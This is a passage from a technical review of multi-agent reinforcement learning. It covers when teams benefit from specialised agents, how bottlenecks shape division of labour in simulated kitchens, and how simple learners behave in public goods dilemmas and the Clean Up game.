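Amir and colleagues make this exact with an ordering called majorisation. One list of efforts majorises another with the same total if moving effort from larger entries to smaller ones can turn the first list into the second. For example, (1, 0) majorises (0.7, 0.3), which majorises (0.5, 0.5). A function $f$ is Schur-convex if concentrating effort never lowers it,

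$$f(x) \ge f(y) \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ majorises } y,$$

and Schur-concave if concentrating effort never raises it. The sum of the squared efforts is Schur-convex, with values of 1, 0.58 and 0.5 for the three lists. The sum of their square roots is Schur-concave, with values of 1, 1.38 and 1.41. The plain sum is both, because it is 1 every time. When a task's score is a sum of one term per agent, it's enough to check whether that term is convex (increasing returns to an individual's effort) or concave (diminishing returns).

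If the inner aggregators are Schur-concave, the heterogeneity gain is zero. In any specialised team, replacing each agent's effort on each task with the team's average effort on that task makes the agents identical without changing any task's total effort or lowering its score. A team of identical agents can therefore match any specialised team.

Conversely, the heterogeneity gain is usually positive when the inner aggregators are strictly Schur-convex, so that concentrating effort always raises a task's score, and the reward increases with every score. The best team of identical agents can then be improved by redistributing its effort so that each task keeps its total but as many agents as possible work on only one task. The exception is when identical agents do best by all putting everything into a single task, because each agent already works on only one task.

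The outer aggregator matters in that exception. Suppose each of two tasks is scored by the sum of the squared efforts, and the reward is the sum of the two scores. Two identical agents earn 2 by both working on the same task, and two specialists also earn 2, so specialising brings no gain. If the reward is instead the sum of the square roots of the scores, starting on a neglected task is worth more than extra progress on the other. Identical agents then earn 1.41 however they divide their effort, while specialists still earn 2. Changing only the outer aggregator raises the gain from 0 to 0.59.

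A further theorem, which concerns the outer aggregator alone, shows that there is no heterogeneity gain under three conditions: the task scores always add up to the same total, a task that nobody works on scores zero, and the outer aggregator is strictly Schur-convex. The team then does best by putting all its effort into one task, which identical agents can do. Roles are therefore most valuable when a task rewards concentrated effort and the team needs many tasks done.

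In two familiar games, whether a team needs specialists depends on whether its members can divide their effort. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several colonels spread their troops over battlefields and win a field if their combined force there exceeds the enemy's. Only the total on each field counts, so identical colonels do as well as specialised ones, just as players who can divide their contributions don't need roles to meet a threshold. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect an item when enough of them stand on its square. Each agent can only be on one square at a time, so four identical agents facing two items that each need two collectors all go to the same item. To collect both, the agents need to differ, with two going to each item.

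### What learning teams earned

The theorems concern the best possible allocations, which learning agents may not find. To test whether they do, Amir and colleagues trained some teams in which each agent had its own network and others in which all agents shared one. The measured gain is the difference in reward between the two kinds of team. In their simplest test, a one-step game with nothing to observe, they tried all nine combinations of minimum, mean and maximum. The results with two agents and two tasks were as follows.

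| Outer aggregator | Inner aggregator | Divisible effort: predicted gain | Measured | One task per agent: predicted gain | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | 0.5 | 0.504 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Mean | Maximum | 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | Mean | 0 | 0.000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The six other combinations | | 0 | −0.003 to 0.003 | 0 | 0.0 |

With four agents and four tasks, the teams' results matched the theory a little less closely when effort was divisible. The theory predicts a gain of 0.75 for the first two rows, and the teams achieved 0.69 and 0.72.

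The researchers then used the same rewards in environments where agents have to move. In Multi-goal-capture, two agents steer towards two goals, and an agent's effort on a goal is its relative closeness to it. An agent on one goal has an effort of 1 there and 0 on the other, and an agent midway between them has 0.5 on each. With the minimum outside and the maximum inside, agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint, while agents with separate networks each went to a different goal. The measured gain was 0.21. It was 0.12 with the mean outside and the maximum inside, and never above 0.01 in the other seven cases. These gains are smaller than in the one-step game, where an agent can put all its effort into a task without travelling to it first.

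The pattern also held in a game of tag, in which two learning chasers pursued two runners that followed fixed rules. When the reward depended on catching both runners and one chaser was enough for each, separate networks earned 3.47 more than a shared one. Chasers that shared a network tended to chase the same runner. The evidence for one of the three predicted gains is weak, since the gain with the mean outside and the maximum inside averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44 across nine runs.

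A football drill tested the theory outside its strict assumptions, because the team's reward also depended on moving the ball towards the goal and keeping an opponent away from it. Separate networks produced gains of 1.76 and 1.18 under the two rewards that favour specialists in theory. The difference was close to zero under two control rewards, which suggests that the benefit of separate networks in football depends on the reward.

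In these tests, the researchers chose the aggregators with the theory in mind. They also built an algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), that looks for rewards favouring specialists without using the theorems. It trains a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network in the same environment, measures the difference in their returns $G$, and adjusts the environment's parameters $\theta$ to widen it:

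$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \left[ G^\theta(\pi_{\text{het}}) - G^\theta(\pi_{\text{hom}}) \right].$$

Both teams keep learning as the environment changes. This version of the method computes the gradient by differentiating through the simulator, so the simulator must be differentiable. Subtracting the gradient instead of adding it would search for environments where identical policies are good enough.

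For Multi-goal-capture, the parameters controlled the shape of the two aggregators. In one version, each aggregator was a weighted average in which an effort or score $x$ had a weight proportional to $e^{tx}$. This is the ordinary mean when $t$ is 0, close to the maximum when $t$ is large and positive, and close to the minimum when $t$ is large and negative. For two agents and two tasks with divisible effort, Amir and colleagues proved a lower bound on the gain from specialising when the outer parameter is zero or negative. The bound is 0.23 when the inner parameter is 1 and 0.49 when it is 5, so the value of specialising rises gradually as a task comes to depend more on its most committed worker.

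The search started from two plain means and pushed the inner aggregator towards the maximum and the outer one towards the minimum. It did the same when the researchers started it on the wrong side, with the inner parameter at −5 and the outer one at 5. After 100 million frames of training, the inner parameter averaged 23 and the outer one −17 over three runs. This is good evidence that the theory identifies the right rewards in a game with movement, although the search only chose among the shapes the researchers had given it.

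### One network, several jobs

The theory is about differences in behaviour, but the measured gain is the advantage of separate networks over a shared one. Agents that share a network can still behave differently if it receives different inputs for each of them. Amir and colleagues demonstrated this in Multi-goal-capture by giving agents with a shared network a sensor that detected nearby teammates. As they extended the sensor's range, the advantage of separate networks shrank and then vanished, because the agents could sense where the others were and head for different goals. The team still needed its members to act differently, but they no longer needed separate networks to do so.

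Giving each agent an index number can have the same effect. An index stays the same from game to game, so it can support lasting roles. Agents with a sensor but no index divide the labour according to where they are, so an agent that goes left in one game may go right in the next.

Separate networks are a disadvantage in training because each agent learns only from its own experience, whereas agents that share a network learn from the experience of all of them. This matters most when a team has to act alike. In one of the one-step games, eight agents each chose among eight tasks and earned a reward only if they all chose the same one. Agents choosing at random would manage this about once in two million attempts. With a shared network, the whole team has the same leaning towards a task, but eight separate networks each have to develop it. After 12 million frames, teams with separate networks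 earned on average 0.75 less than those with a shared one, out of a maximum of 1.

In theory the gain in that game is zero, because separate networks could learn the same policy as a shared one. Amir and colleagues found that longer training brought the negative gains back to zero. A shared network can therefore perform better after a fixed amount of training because it learns faster, even when separate networks could eventually do as well or better.

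As a compromise, some methods share only certain layers of the network, block different connections for different agents, or use a second network to generate each agent's weights. Others add an intrinsic reward for behaving differently from other agents. Researchers developing these methods have generally assumed that the task benefits from diversity. When all agents need to do the same thing, a reward for being different pushes the team away from its best policy.

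### Bottlenecks

So far, the advantage of specialising has come from the reward. Amir and colleagues leave open when the workings of the environment alone can make specialising advantageous. For example, two cooks in a kitchen with one pot get in each other's way even if the restaurant pays them both the same for every soup.

One way to approach this comes from computing. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from running a program on several processors when only part of the work can proceed in parallel. For a task with several parts, let $f_i$ be the share of a lone worker's time that part $i$ takes, and let $C_i$ be the number of workers who can do that part at once. The speed-up from $N$ generalists, who each carry out the whole task, is at most

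$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / \min(N, C_i)},$$

provided that the parts don't overlap in time. This is a measure of the task's parallelisability.

Suppose a lone cook needs 20 steps to make a soup, 10 for gathering ingredients and 10 at the pot. With two pots, two generalists can work side by side and $S$ is 2, so they make a soup every 10 steps. With only one pot, $S = 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5/1) = 1.33$, or a soup every 15 steps. If the ingredients are also behind a doorway that only one cook can use at a time, $S$ is 1 and the second generalist adds nothing.

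Two specialists can do better than two generalists in the kitchen with one pot, but only if the two jobs take roughly the same time. If one gathers while the other works the pot, they finish a soup every 10 steps. Specialists can go no faster than the slower job, however. If gathering takes 15 steps and the pot takes 5, they need 15 steps per soup, because the cook at the pot keeps waiting for ingredients. By the formula, two generalists sharing the pot need only 12.5.

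Generalists can sometimes avoid the queue. In the first one-pot kitchen, one cook could gather while the other used the pot, and then they could swap, making a soup every 10 steps without fixed roles. The formula excludes this possibility because it doesn't allow the parts to overlap. *Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (2026) describes seven experiments in which bottlenecks explained when pairs of people and pairs of learning agents specialised. Occasionally, the learning agents overcame a bottleneck through precise timing that human pairs could not achieve.

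Specialists can also create bottlenecks, for example if everyone has to wait for the one agent that serves the soup. In *Too Many Specialists*, Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) examined inefficiencies and bottlenecks among agents that had to collaborate without prior coordination.

### Specialisation in simulated kitchens

To compare these predictions with learned behaviour, researchers need a measure of how specialised two agents are. The heterogeneity gain won't do, because it measures how much a group can benefit from differences and not how different its members have become. One suitable measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the shares of their actions that the two agents devote to each part of the task, and let $Q$ be the average of the two. The divergence is

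$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_1(k)\log_2\frac{P_1(k)}{Q(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_2(k)\log_2\frac{P_2(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when both agents divide their work the same way and 1 when they have no job in common. If one agent spends three quarters of its actions gathering and one quarter cooking, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is only 0.19, so high values require nearly separate jobs. The measure uses totals for the whole game, so two agents that swap jobs halfway through score 0.

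Researchers used this measure in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which agents move around a small grid to cook, plate and serve soup. They trained five pairs of agents in each of 3,200 kitchens, which differed in floor plan, equipment and recipe, and analysed the best-scoring pair from each kitchen. Each agent had its own network. Agents also received bonuses for useful steps, such as adding a needed onion to the pot, but the researchers phased these out over the first quarter of training, so the reward was fully shared only after that.

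The pairs tended towards one extreme or the other. In about 49% of cases the divergence was above 0.9, and in 22% it was below 0.1. Specialisation was higher in kitchens with one pot than in kitchens with two (0.77 against 0.57), and it rose with the number of narrow passages, from 0.61 in the most open kitchens to 0.86 in the most constricted. The total number of workstations made no significant difference.

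As expected, agents specialised less where the predicted speed-up from generalists was greater, but the correlation was moderate, at −0.49. A classifier based on the predicted speed-up was right for 93% of the kitchens it labelled as suited to specialists, but only 46% of those it labelled as suited to generalists. Many pairs had specialised without a clear reason in the layout. Pairs in larger kitchens also specialised more, even after the researchers controlled for bottlenecks.

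A second experiment therefore held the grid at 5 × 5 squares and varied the dividers, the number of pots and the recipe. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the classifier was right in 91% of its test cases. Average divergence was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two, while average reward was 14.9 and 18.9 respectively. A second pot makes any team faster and also removes a reason to specialise, so these averages don't mean that specialising lowered the reward.

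A third experiment tested the effect of size directly. The agents receive a description of every square on the grid, so a larger grid gives their networks more to process even if the extra squares are irrelevant. The researchers compared kitchens of seven sizes. In one version, they added only empty space that the agents couldn't reach, so the best strategy stayed the same. For a soup with three onions, that strategy was for both agents to be generalists. The average divergence rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.71 in the largest, while the average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.5.

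Reward fell partly because some pairs never learned to cook, which happened in half of the runs in the largest kitchen. Specialisation was higher in every larger kitchen than in the smallest, but it didn't rise steadily with size. The trend was clearer when the agents also had more floor to explore. When the soup needed only one onion, kitchen size had no reliable effect on reward.

A likely reason is that a specialist's job is easier to learn. A generalist has to learn the whole recipe and every route through the kitchen, while a specialist can earn rewards with a few actions along one path. Once one agent has learned to fetch onions, its partner gains most by learning the remaining steps, and the pair can get stuck in that division of labour. *Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* likewise attributes some of the differences between people and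 learning agents to biases in training. So when learners divide the work, researchers still have to compare their reward with that of a competent pair of generalists before concluding that the task favoured specialists.

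## Simulations of simple learners in the abstract game

When each agent keeps its own payoff, it again has an incentive to free ride. In the linear game, selfish learners should stop contributing once they have learned the payoffs accurately, unless contributing now changes what the others do later. Yet simple learners often keep contributing, about half of the time in some simulations.

Agents may still contribute for several reasons. An agent that acts at random in 10% of rounds contributes in about 5% of rounds, even if it has learned that free riding earns more reward. An agent may also contribute because it hasn't learned this yet, in which case further training should change its behaviour. Or its contributions may bring a reward later, for example because its neighbours respond to them, in which case they may persist. Researchers can distinguish these cases by switching off exploration,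 training for longer, or checking whether a single agent would earn more by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

### Why free riding is harder to learn in large groups

In a large group, an agent's payoff depends mostly on what the others do, so the effect of its own choice is hard to detect. Tamura and Morita (2024), in *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning*, studied this in the linear game with groups of 2 to 1,000 agents. Each agent contributed one token or none, and observed only its own last choice and the share of the others who had contributed in the previous round. Because that share can take many values, each agent was a Q-learner with a neural network instead of a table. The discount factor was 0.9. Each group played 30 games of 20 rounds, and the researchers measured contributions in the last 20 games.

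Contributions rose with group size and levelled off near 50%. When a token returned between 0.4 and 0.7 tokens to its contributor, the average reached 45% in groups of 12 to 20 agents and stayed near 50% even in groups of 1,000. Larger groups also contributed more at every discount factor tested, from 0.6 to 0.99.

Suppose each contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to every member and the other agents contribute at random half of the time. Free riding then earns 0.5 tokens more than contributing in every round, whatever the group size. But the totals an agent compares, which include discounted future rewards, grow with group size.

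| Group size | Value of contributing now | Value of free riding now | Difference, as a share of the larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 47.0 | 47.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 2,497.0 | 2,497.5 | 0.02% |

In a group of 20, an error of about 1% in the network's estimates is enough to rank the two actions wrongly. If the errors favour each action equally often, agents contribute about half the time.

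Exploration explains very little of this. The agents made random exploratory moves only about 2% of the time by the 11th game and about 1% by the last. They contribute because of errors in estimation, and Tamura and Morita acknowledge that the point at which agents start choosing at random depends on the training time and the number of layers in the network. Better-trained agents should therefore free ride in groups where these agents contributed half of the time. The 50% ceiling also matches people poorly, since participants in one experiment with groups of 40 gave more than half of what they had.

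Tamura and Morita report averages for whole groups. These averages would be the same whether half of the agents always contributed and the rest never did, or every agent contributed half of the time, so they are not evidence for or against specialisation.

Small groups can make similar mistakes if they learn too quickly from early experience. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024), five agents observed nothing and each stored only two estimated values, one for contributing and one for free riding. They chose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value and the temperature $T$ sets how much the agent explores. In one game, a contribution cost 1 and returned 0.9 to every member, so free riding always earned 0.1 more. At a temperature of 0.5, agents that knew the exact values would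 contribute 45% of the time. After 500 rounds, agents with a high learning rate and a low discount factor contributed 85% of the time.

Mintz and Fu warn that agents can settle on an action too early when rewards are large relative to the temperature. For example, if all five agents contribute, each earns 3.5. An agent whose estimate for free riding is still near 0 will then try it only about once in 1,000 rounds, so it is unlikely to discover within 500 rounds that free riding would earn 3.6. Such contributions may persist for a long time, but only until the agents have explored enough.

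The temperature could also evolve. Agents died at random while they were learning, and copies of the more successful agents were more likely to replace them. Depending on how the reward grew with the number of contributors, selection raised the temperature, lowered it or moved it towards an intermediate value. When the temperature was raised directly, contributions first increased and then went to 50%, the rate produced by random choice. A group's contributions can therefore change because its members explore more or less, even if the incentives stay the same.

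### Learners that observe their neighbours

Contributing is more likely to bring a later reward when the same agents keep meeting and can see what the others have done. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated 10,000 agents on a square grid whose edges wrapped around, so that each had four permanent neighbours. In every round, each agent started a five-player linear game with its neighbours and learned from its payoff in that game. It observed only whether more than half, exactly half or fewer than half of its neighbours had contributed. These three states and the two possible actions gave each agent's Q-table six entries. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 1%.

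The Q-learners started to contribute once the multiplier passed about 3.29, at which a token returns 0.66 tokens to its contributor. Agents that imitated each other started to contribute only at about 4.59. An imitator compares its payoff with a neighbour's, and the more the neighbour has earned, the more likely the imitator is to copy it. Imitators sustain contributions by forming clusters, in which contributors mostly benefit each other. Contributors among the Q-learners were scattered across the grid, with no visible clusters.

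To see why they contributed, take a multiplier of 3.32, just above the point at which contributions appear. Most agents were in neighbourhoods where free riders outnumbered contributors. This single state covers two situations with very different payoffs:

| Neighbours who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free riding |
|---|---|---|
| None of four | −0.34 | 0 |
| One of four | 0.33 | 0.66 |

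Free riding earns more than contributing in both rows, but if everyone free rides, a neighbourhood in the second row falls into the first, where nobody earns anything. Contributing helps to avoid this and can lead to a state with more contributors, so an agent that gives enough weight to the future can learn to contribute in a poor neighbourhood. As its neighbours adjust, however, the advantage of contributing disappears. Zheng and colleagues followed a typical agent and found that free riding usually had the higher value in this state, but contributing sometimes overtook it. The population settled at a steady level of contributions while individual agents kept switching between contributing and free riding, so no lasting roles developed.

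Random moves would produce contributions in only about 0.5% of choices, so they can't account for the change at 3.29. Contributions appeared only when the learning rate was low and the discount factor high, so that agents retained past experience and valued future rewards. A review by Zheng and colleagues describes a similar result for two Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. The pair cooperated most when both learned in this way, repeating choices that had gone well and changing those that had gone badly.

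The 2024 comparison with imitators changes both the learning rule and the information available to the learners, so the lower multiplier is evidence for the combined effect of Q-learning and observing neighbours. Isolating the effect of observation would require a comparison with Q-learners that play the same game but can't see their neighbours.

In another version, agents could opt out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1. The multiplier needed for contributions fell to about 2.02. A value close to 2 is expected, because when everyone in a group contributes, each member earns the multiplier minus 1, which exceeds 1 once the multiplier is above 2. At first many agents opted out, which left free riders with almost nobody to exploit. Once free riders became rare, contributing earned more than opting out, and contributors returned.

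In this version, raising the multiplier between 2.13 and 2.50 reduced contributions, because agents began to waver between opting out and free riding. Their neighbours' behaviour became less predictable, and giving more weight to future rewards no longer consistently increased contributions.

### Taking turns and developing partial roles

Agents that can count contributors and remember their own last action need an even lower multiplier. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed Q-learners on a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join a whole group. As before, each agent started a five-player game with its four neighbours on a grid, but it could now act differently in each of the five games it belonged to. In each game, it observed its own last action and how many of the other four had contributed, which gave it ten possible states. The learning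 parameters were the same as in Zheng and colleagues' study.

Contributions appeared when the return per token, $\hat r$, passed about 0.53, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.7. Li and colleagues traced this to a change in how free riders responded when one other member of the group contributed. Below this return, they went on free riding. Above it, they contributed in the next round, and the earlier contributor could rest. A contributor acting alone earns $\hat r - 1$, which is negative, and a free rider with one contributor in the group earns $\hat r$. Ignoring exploration, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ gains from starting such an exchange if

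$$(\hat r - 1) + \gamma \hat r > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat r > \frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the return must exceed 0.526. A fuller formula that allows for 1% exploration puts the threshold at 0.531, and in the simulation it was about 0.533. A lower discount factor raises the threshold. At 0.5, for example, the return would have to exceed 0.67. More exploration also raises the threshold, because random moves interrupt the exchange.

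This is a form of turn-taking, and it is based on the agents' own interest, unlike contributions that result from bad estimates. But it works poorly in the linear game. At a return of 0.534, two agents who alternate each earn 0.068 over two rounds, half of what they would earn if both contributed every round.

At intermediate returns, the agents also developed partial roles, in which they sometimes contributed and sometimes free rode. With a return of 0.72 on a 30 × 30 grid, they formed a chessboard pattern in which agents on one colour contributed in about 36% of the games they started and agents on the other colour in about 58%. All positions were identical and all agents followed the same learning rule, so the differences arose through learning. No single round showed the pattern. It appeared only when the researchers averaged over a long period, in this case 100 million steps after an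 initial 10 billion.

How long the differences lasted depended on the return. At 0.6, neighbouring groups could swap high and low contribution levels over time. At 0.72, the differences were more stable. When the return passed about 0.8, average contributions rose sharply, the differences narrowed and the chessboard pattern began to break up.

Specialisation brings no gain in the linear game, but the chessboard pattern may affect how many contributions the agents make. A complete chessboard doesn't fit on a grid whose edges wrap around if each side has an odd number of squares, so Li and colleagues compared odd and even grids. They concluded that the pattern increased contributions at intermediate returns and reduced them at higher ones.

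### When some agents face a greater risk

In a threshold game, a selfish agent may contribute because its contribution could decide whether the group succeeds. Merhej and colleagues studied groups whose members have different amounts to lose. They trained 200 Roth–Erev learners on their six-player collective-risk dilemma, in which a group needs three contributors. They drew the groups at random throughout training, and each agent updated its propensities at least 30,000 times. Agents observed only their own actions and payoffs, so they could not respond to particular partners.

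Half of the agents faced a higher risk of loss and half a lower one. If a group failed, for example, its high-risk members might have a 70% chance of losing most of what they had left, and its low-risk members a 30% chance. Merhej and colleagues kept the average risk at 50% and widened the gap between the two halves. High-risk agents contributed more and low-risk agents less, but the increase was smaller than the decrease, so groups reached the target less often. Success rates fell most when low-risk agents faced no risk and high-risk agents were certain to suffer the loss if their group failed.

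In that extreme case, random grouping makes it difficult for high-risk agents to compensate. Even if they always contributed, about a third of the groups would fail because they would contain fewer than three high-risk members. The high-risk learners did not always contribute, and they contributed less than the researchers' selfish benchmark, which assumes that all agents with the same risk change their behaviour together.

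A small inequality, with individual risks 10 percentage points above or below the average, reduced success at an average risk of 10%, where low-risk agents again faced no risk. It had little or no effect at average risks of 30% or more. When the average risk was 50% and the inequality was large, the social benchmark, which maximises total wealth, required low-risk agents to contribute more than was in their own interest. Low-risk independent learners instead stopped contributing as their risk approached zero.

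The contributions that remained were not a Nash equilibrium, because at every risk level tested, any one agent would have gained by never contributing while the other 199 kept their policies. Merhej and colleagues suggest that agents fail to discover this because many change their behaviour at once. If several free ride more at the same time, their groups fail more often, and free riding earns less than it would for one agent acting alone.

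The learning rule may also contribute. All payoffs in this version are losses or zero, so an action's propensity tends to fall when an agent uses it. With the forgetting rate of 0.001 that the researchers chose, an agent's propensities settle only when the two actions account for roughly equal total losses,

$$p L_C \approx (1-p) L_F,$$

where $p$ is the probability of contributing, and $L_C$ and $L_F$ are the average losses per game from contributing and from free riding. Suppose these losses are 0.20 and 0.15. An agent that maximised its payoff would always free ride, but this rule leads it to contribute about 43% of the time. More training wouldn't remove contributions of this kind, because they are stable under the learning rule even though free riding would pay more.

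The model's design set the two levels of risk, so the difference between high-risk and low-risk agents is a learned response to imposed roles. This difference also applies to the population as a whole. Groups change every game, so three members of a group cannot become its regular contributors.

### Uncertainty, messages and added rewards

Agents may also contribute because they don't know which game they are playing. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (*Learning in public goods games*, 2025) trained pairs and trios of agents on one-round games with varying multipliers. Pairs faced multipliers of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. At 0.5, contributing reduces the group's total payoff. At 1.5, the game is a dilemma, and at 2.5 or 3.5, even a selfish agent does best by contributing. The agents used policy-gradient learning with small neural networks, and some observed the multiplier only with random error.

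When both agents knew the multiplier and couldn't communicate, they learned to free ride at 1.5 and to contribute at 2.5 and 3.5. An agent with very noisy observations contributed 36% of the time at 1.5, because it couldn't reliably distinguish this dilemma from games in which contributing was in its own interest. It also contributed too little in those games. Such a policy can be sensible on average across all four games without solving the dilemma.

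Allowing messages greatly increased contributions in some cases. When both agents had slightly noisy observations and a statistical model for interpreting them, contributions at a multiplier of 1.5 rose from 15% to 67%. When only one agent was uncertain and had no such model, messages from the informed agent raised the uncertain agent's contributions at the same multiplier from 36% to 96%, while the informed agent exploited those contributions. This deception didn't appear with deep Q-learning.

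The agents did not learn to communicate from their payoffs alone. Orzan and colleagues added terms to the training objective that encouraged agents to vary their messages with their observations and to respond to the messages they received. In the three-player game with noisy observations, combining messages with a statistical model also raised contributions from 2% to 77% at a multiplier of 0.5. Every contribution at that multiplier made the group poorer, so the increase reflects a failure to learn the game.

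Researchers can also increase contributions by changing the reward. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), an agent's reward was a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get by playing against a copy of itself. With two players, four coins each and a multiplier of 1.5, contributing costs an agent 1 coin in the actual game, whatever the other does. Against a copy, contributing earns 6 coins and free riding earns 4. Always contributing therefore has a higher reward than never contributing if the payoff against a copy has a weight of more than one third. The added reward increased contributions in the dilemma, as did a reputation system that gave a good reputation to agents who contributed with partners in good standing and free rode on those in bad standing.

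*MAPPO-LCR* (2025) also adds a reward for cooperation. Such methods can be useful for designing cooperative agents, but an agent that contributes under the new reward may be acting selfishly in a game that is no longer a dilemma. We can't infer from its contributions what it would do with the original payoffs.

### Learning where to go

Even when the amount of the good is fixed, selfish learning can make a group worse off. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), agents learned where to move on a ring of 64 patches, but not whether to contribute. Their roles were fixed, with 448 producers and 192 free riders. Producers released a resource that spread slowly to neighbouring patches, and everyone consumed it. Producing reduced a producer's payoff, and crowding reduced every agent's payoff by an amount that rose with the number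 of others on its patch.

Each agent was an independent Q-learner with its own table. It observed, in coarse categories, the amount of resource and the number of agents on its own patch, and how the two adjacent patches compared. This gave it 729 states, and in each it could stay, move left or move right. Training lasted 200 episodes, or about 80,000 decisions per agent. Zhang and Zhao then froze the tables, reduced exploration to 1% and measured how the agents behaved. Welfare is the sum of all payoffs, which equals the benefit from the resource minus the crowding cost and a fixed production cost of 448. The clustering measure is about 1 when producers are scattered at random and rises as they gather on fewer patches.

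| Who learned, with learning rates | Clustering of producers | Resource benefit | Crowding cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 0.9 | 2,998 | 352 | 2,199 |
| Free riders only (0.05) | 0.9 | 2,997 | 344 | 2,205 |
| Producers (0.05) and free riders (0.05) | 7.9 | 3,001 | 576 | 1,977 |
| Producers only (0.05) | 24.7 | 3,066 | 858 | 1,759 |
| Producers (0.05) and free riders (0.0125) | 22.6 | 3,014 | 967 | 1,599 |

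Whenever producers learned, average welfare fell below that of agents moving at random. Producers had learned to move towards richer patches. On poor patches with one richer neighbour, for example, producers that learned alone moved towards it 71% of the time and away from it 8% of the time. There they added more of the resource, which attracted others. To test whether this preference caused the clusters, Zhang and Zhao summarised the learned behaviour as a simple rule and then made movement towards and away from richer patches equally likely. The clusters disappeared in all 50 test runs, and welfare returned to about the level of random movement.

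Clustering barely increased the total benefit, because producers made the same amount wherever they stood and the agents consumed nearly all of it in every case. But it sharply increased the crowding cost. With ten agents on every patch, each agent has a crowding cost of 0.5 and the total is 320. If the same 640 agents gather on half of the patches, each agent's cost is 1 and the total doubles to 640.

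Each agent took account only of how crowding affected its own payoff. The researchers therefore added a toll to the learning reward, equal to the payoff that the others on its patch lost because of its presence. They still measured welfare with the original payoffs. When both types learned at a rate of 0.05, the toll raised welfare from 1,977 to 2,203, about the same as under random movement. When only producers learned, it raised welfare from 1,759 to 2,038, recovering about 63% of the loss.

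The relative learning rates affected welfare and movement. Welfare losses were greatest when producers learned quickly and free riders slowly. In some of these cases, the agents formed bands that travelled around the ring. Left and right are equivalent in the model, but most agents learned to prefer the same direction. In one condition, removing these preferences from the learned policies reduced the number of runs with travelling bands from 49 out of 50 to none. The agents developed this shared convention without communicating, but it did not improve their welfare.

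The convention didn't always last. In runs of 1,600 episodes, policies saved at different times sometimes produced no travelling band, or a band moving the other way. Welfare, however, stayed below the level of random movement at every point measured from episode 20 onward. After 200 episodes, welfare was higher when both types learned at the same rate than when only producers learned, but by the end of the long runs it was lower (1,587 compared with 1,731) because the agents had continued to cluster.

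## Simulations with deep reinforcement learning in the Clean Up game

Agents in the ring simulation learned where to go, but the researchers chose in advance which of them would produce. In Clean Up, any agent can produce or consume the good, and it must learn to do both from images of a small grid world. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game, which has become a standard test for deep reinforcement learners (agents whose policies are neural networks).

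### The rules

Five agents share a grid of 25 by 18 squares, with an orchard in one area and a river in another. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning. It sees a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself. At each of the game's 1,000 steps, it can move, turn, or fire one of two beams, one that cleans the river and one that fines another agent. The cleaning beam has a short range, so an agent has to leave the orchard to clean and can't eat while it is away.

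At each step there is a 50% chance that a new patch of waste appears in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up. If $w$ is the share of the river covered by waste, the probability of new apples is

$$P = 0.125 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{w}{0.4}\right).$$

Apples grow at three quarters of the maximum rate when pollution covers 10% of the river, and at half the maximum rate when it covers 20%. The game begins with the river too dirty for any apples to grow, so nobody can earn anything until someone has cleaned. After that, the group has to remove an average of one patch of pollution every two steps, or about 500 over a game, to stop the pollution from rising.

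An agent that fines another loses 1 point, and the target loses 50. Fines could in principle push free riders to clean, but McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) found in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* that selfish agents fined each other so often early in training that their scores were negative, and then learned to stop.

Later versions of the game change the map, the number of agents and sometimes the payoffs. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, each use of the cleaning beam deducts 1 point, so an agent loses reward by cleaning even when it has nothing more rewarding to do. Scores can therefore be compared within a study but rarely between studies.

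### Checking that the game is a dilemma

In the linear game, the payoff formula shows that a player gains by free riding. Clean Up has no such formula, because cooperating and free riding are whole policies rather than single actions, and their payoffs depend on how well the agents carry them out. Hughes and colleagues therefore measured the payoffs by experiment. They created free riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators by giving the other agents a small group reward. They then compared groups with different numbers of each.

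Let $R_c(\ell)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ be the average scores of cooperators and free riders in a group with $\ell$ cooperators. If $\ell$ of the other agents cooperate, an agent can expect $R_c(\ell+1)$ from cooperating and $R_d(\ell)$ from free riding. A Schelling diagram plots these two quantities. The game is a social dilemma if agents do better when all cooperate than when none do, if a cooperator does better among cooperators than among free riders, and if free riding beats cooperating for at least some values of $\ell$. The researchers call the motive for free riding fear if free riding scores higher when few others cooperate, and greed if it scores higher when many do.

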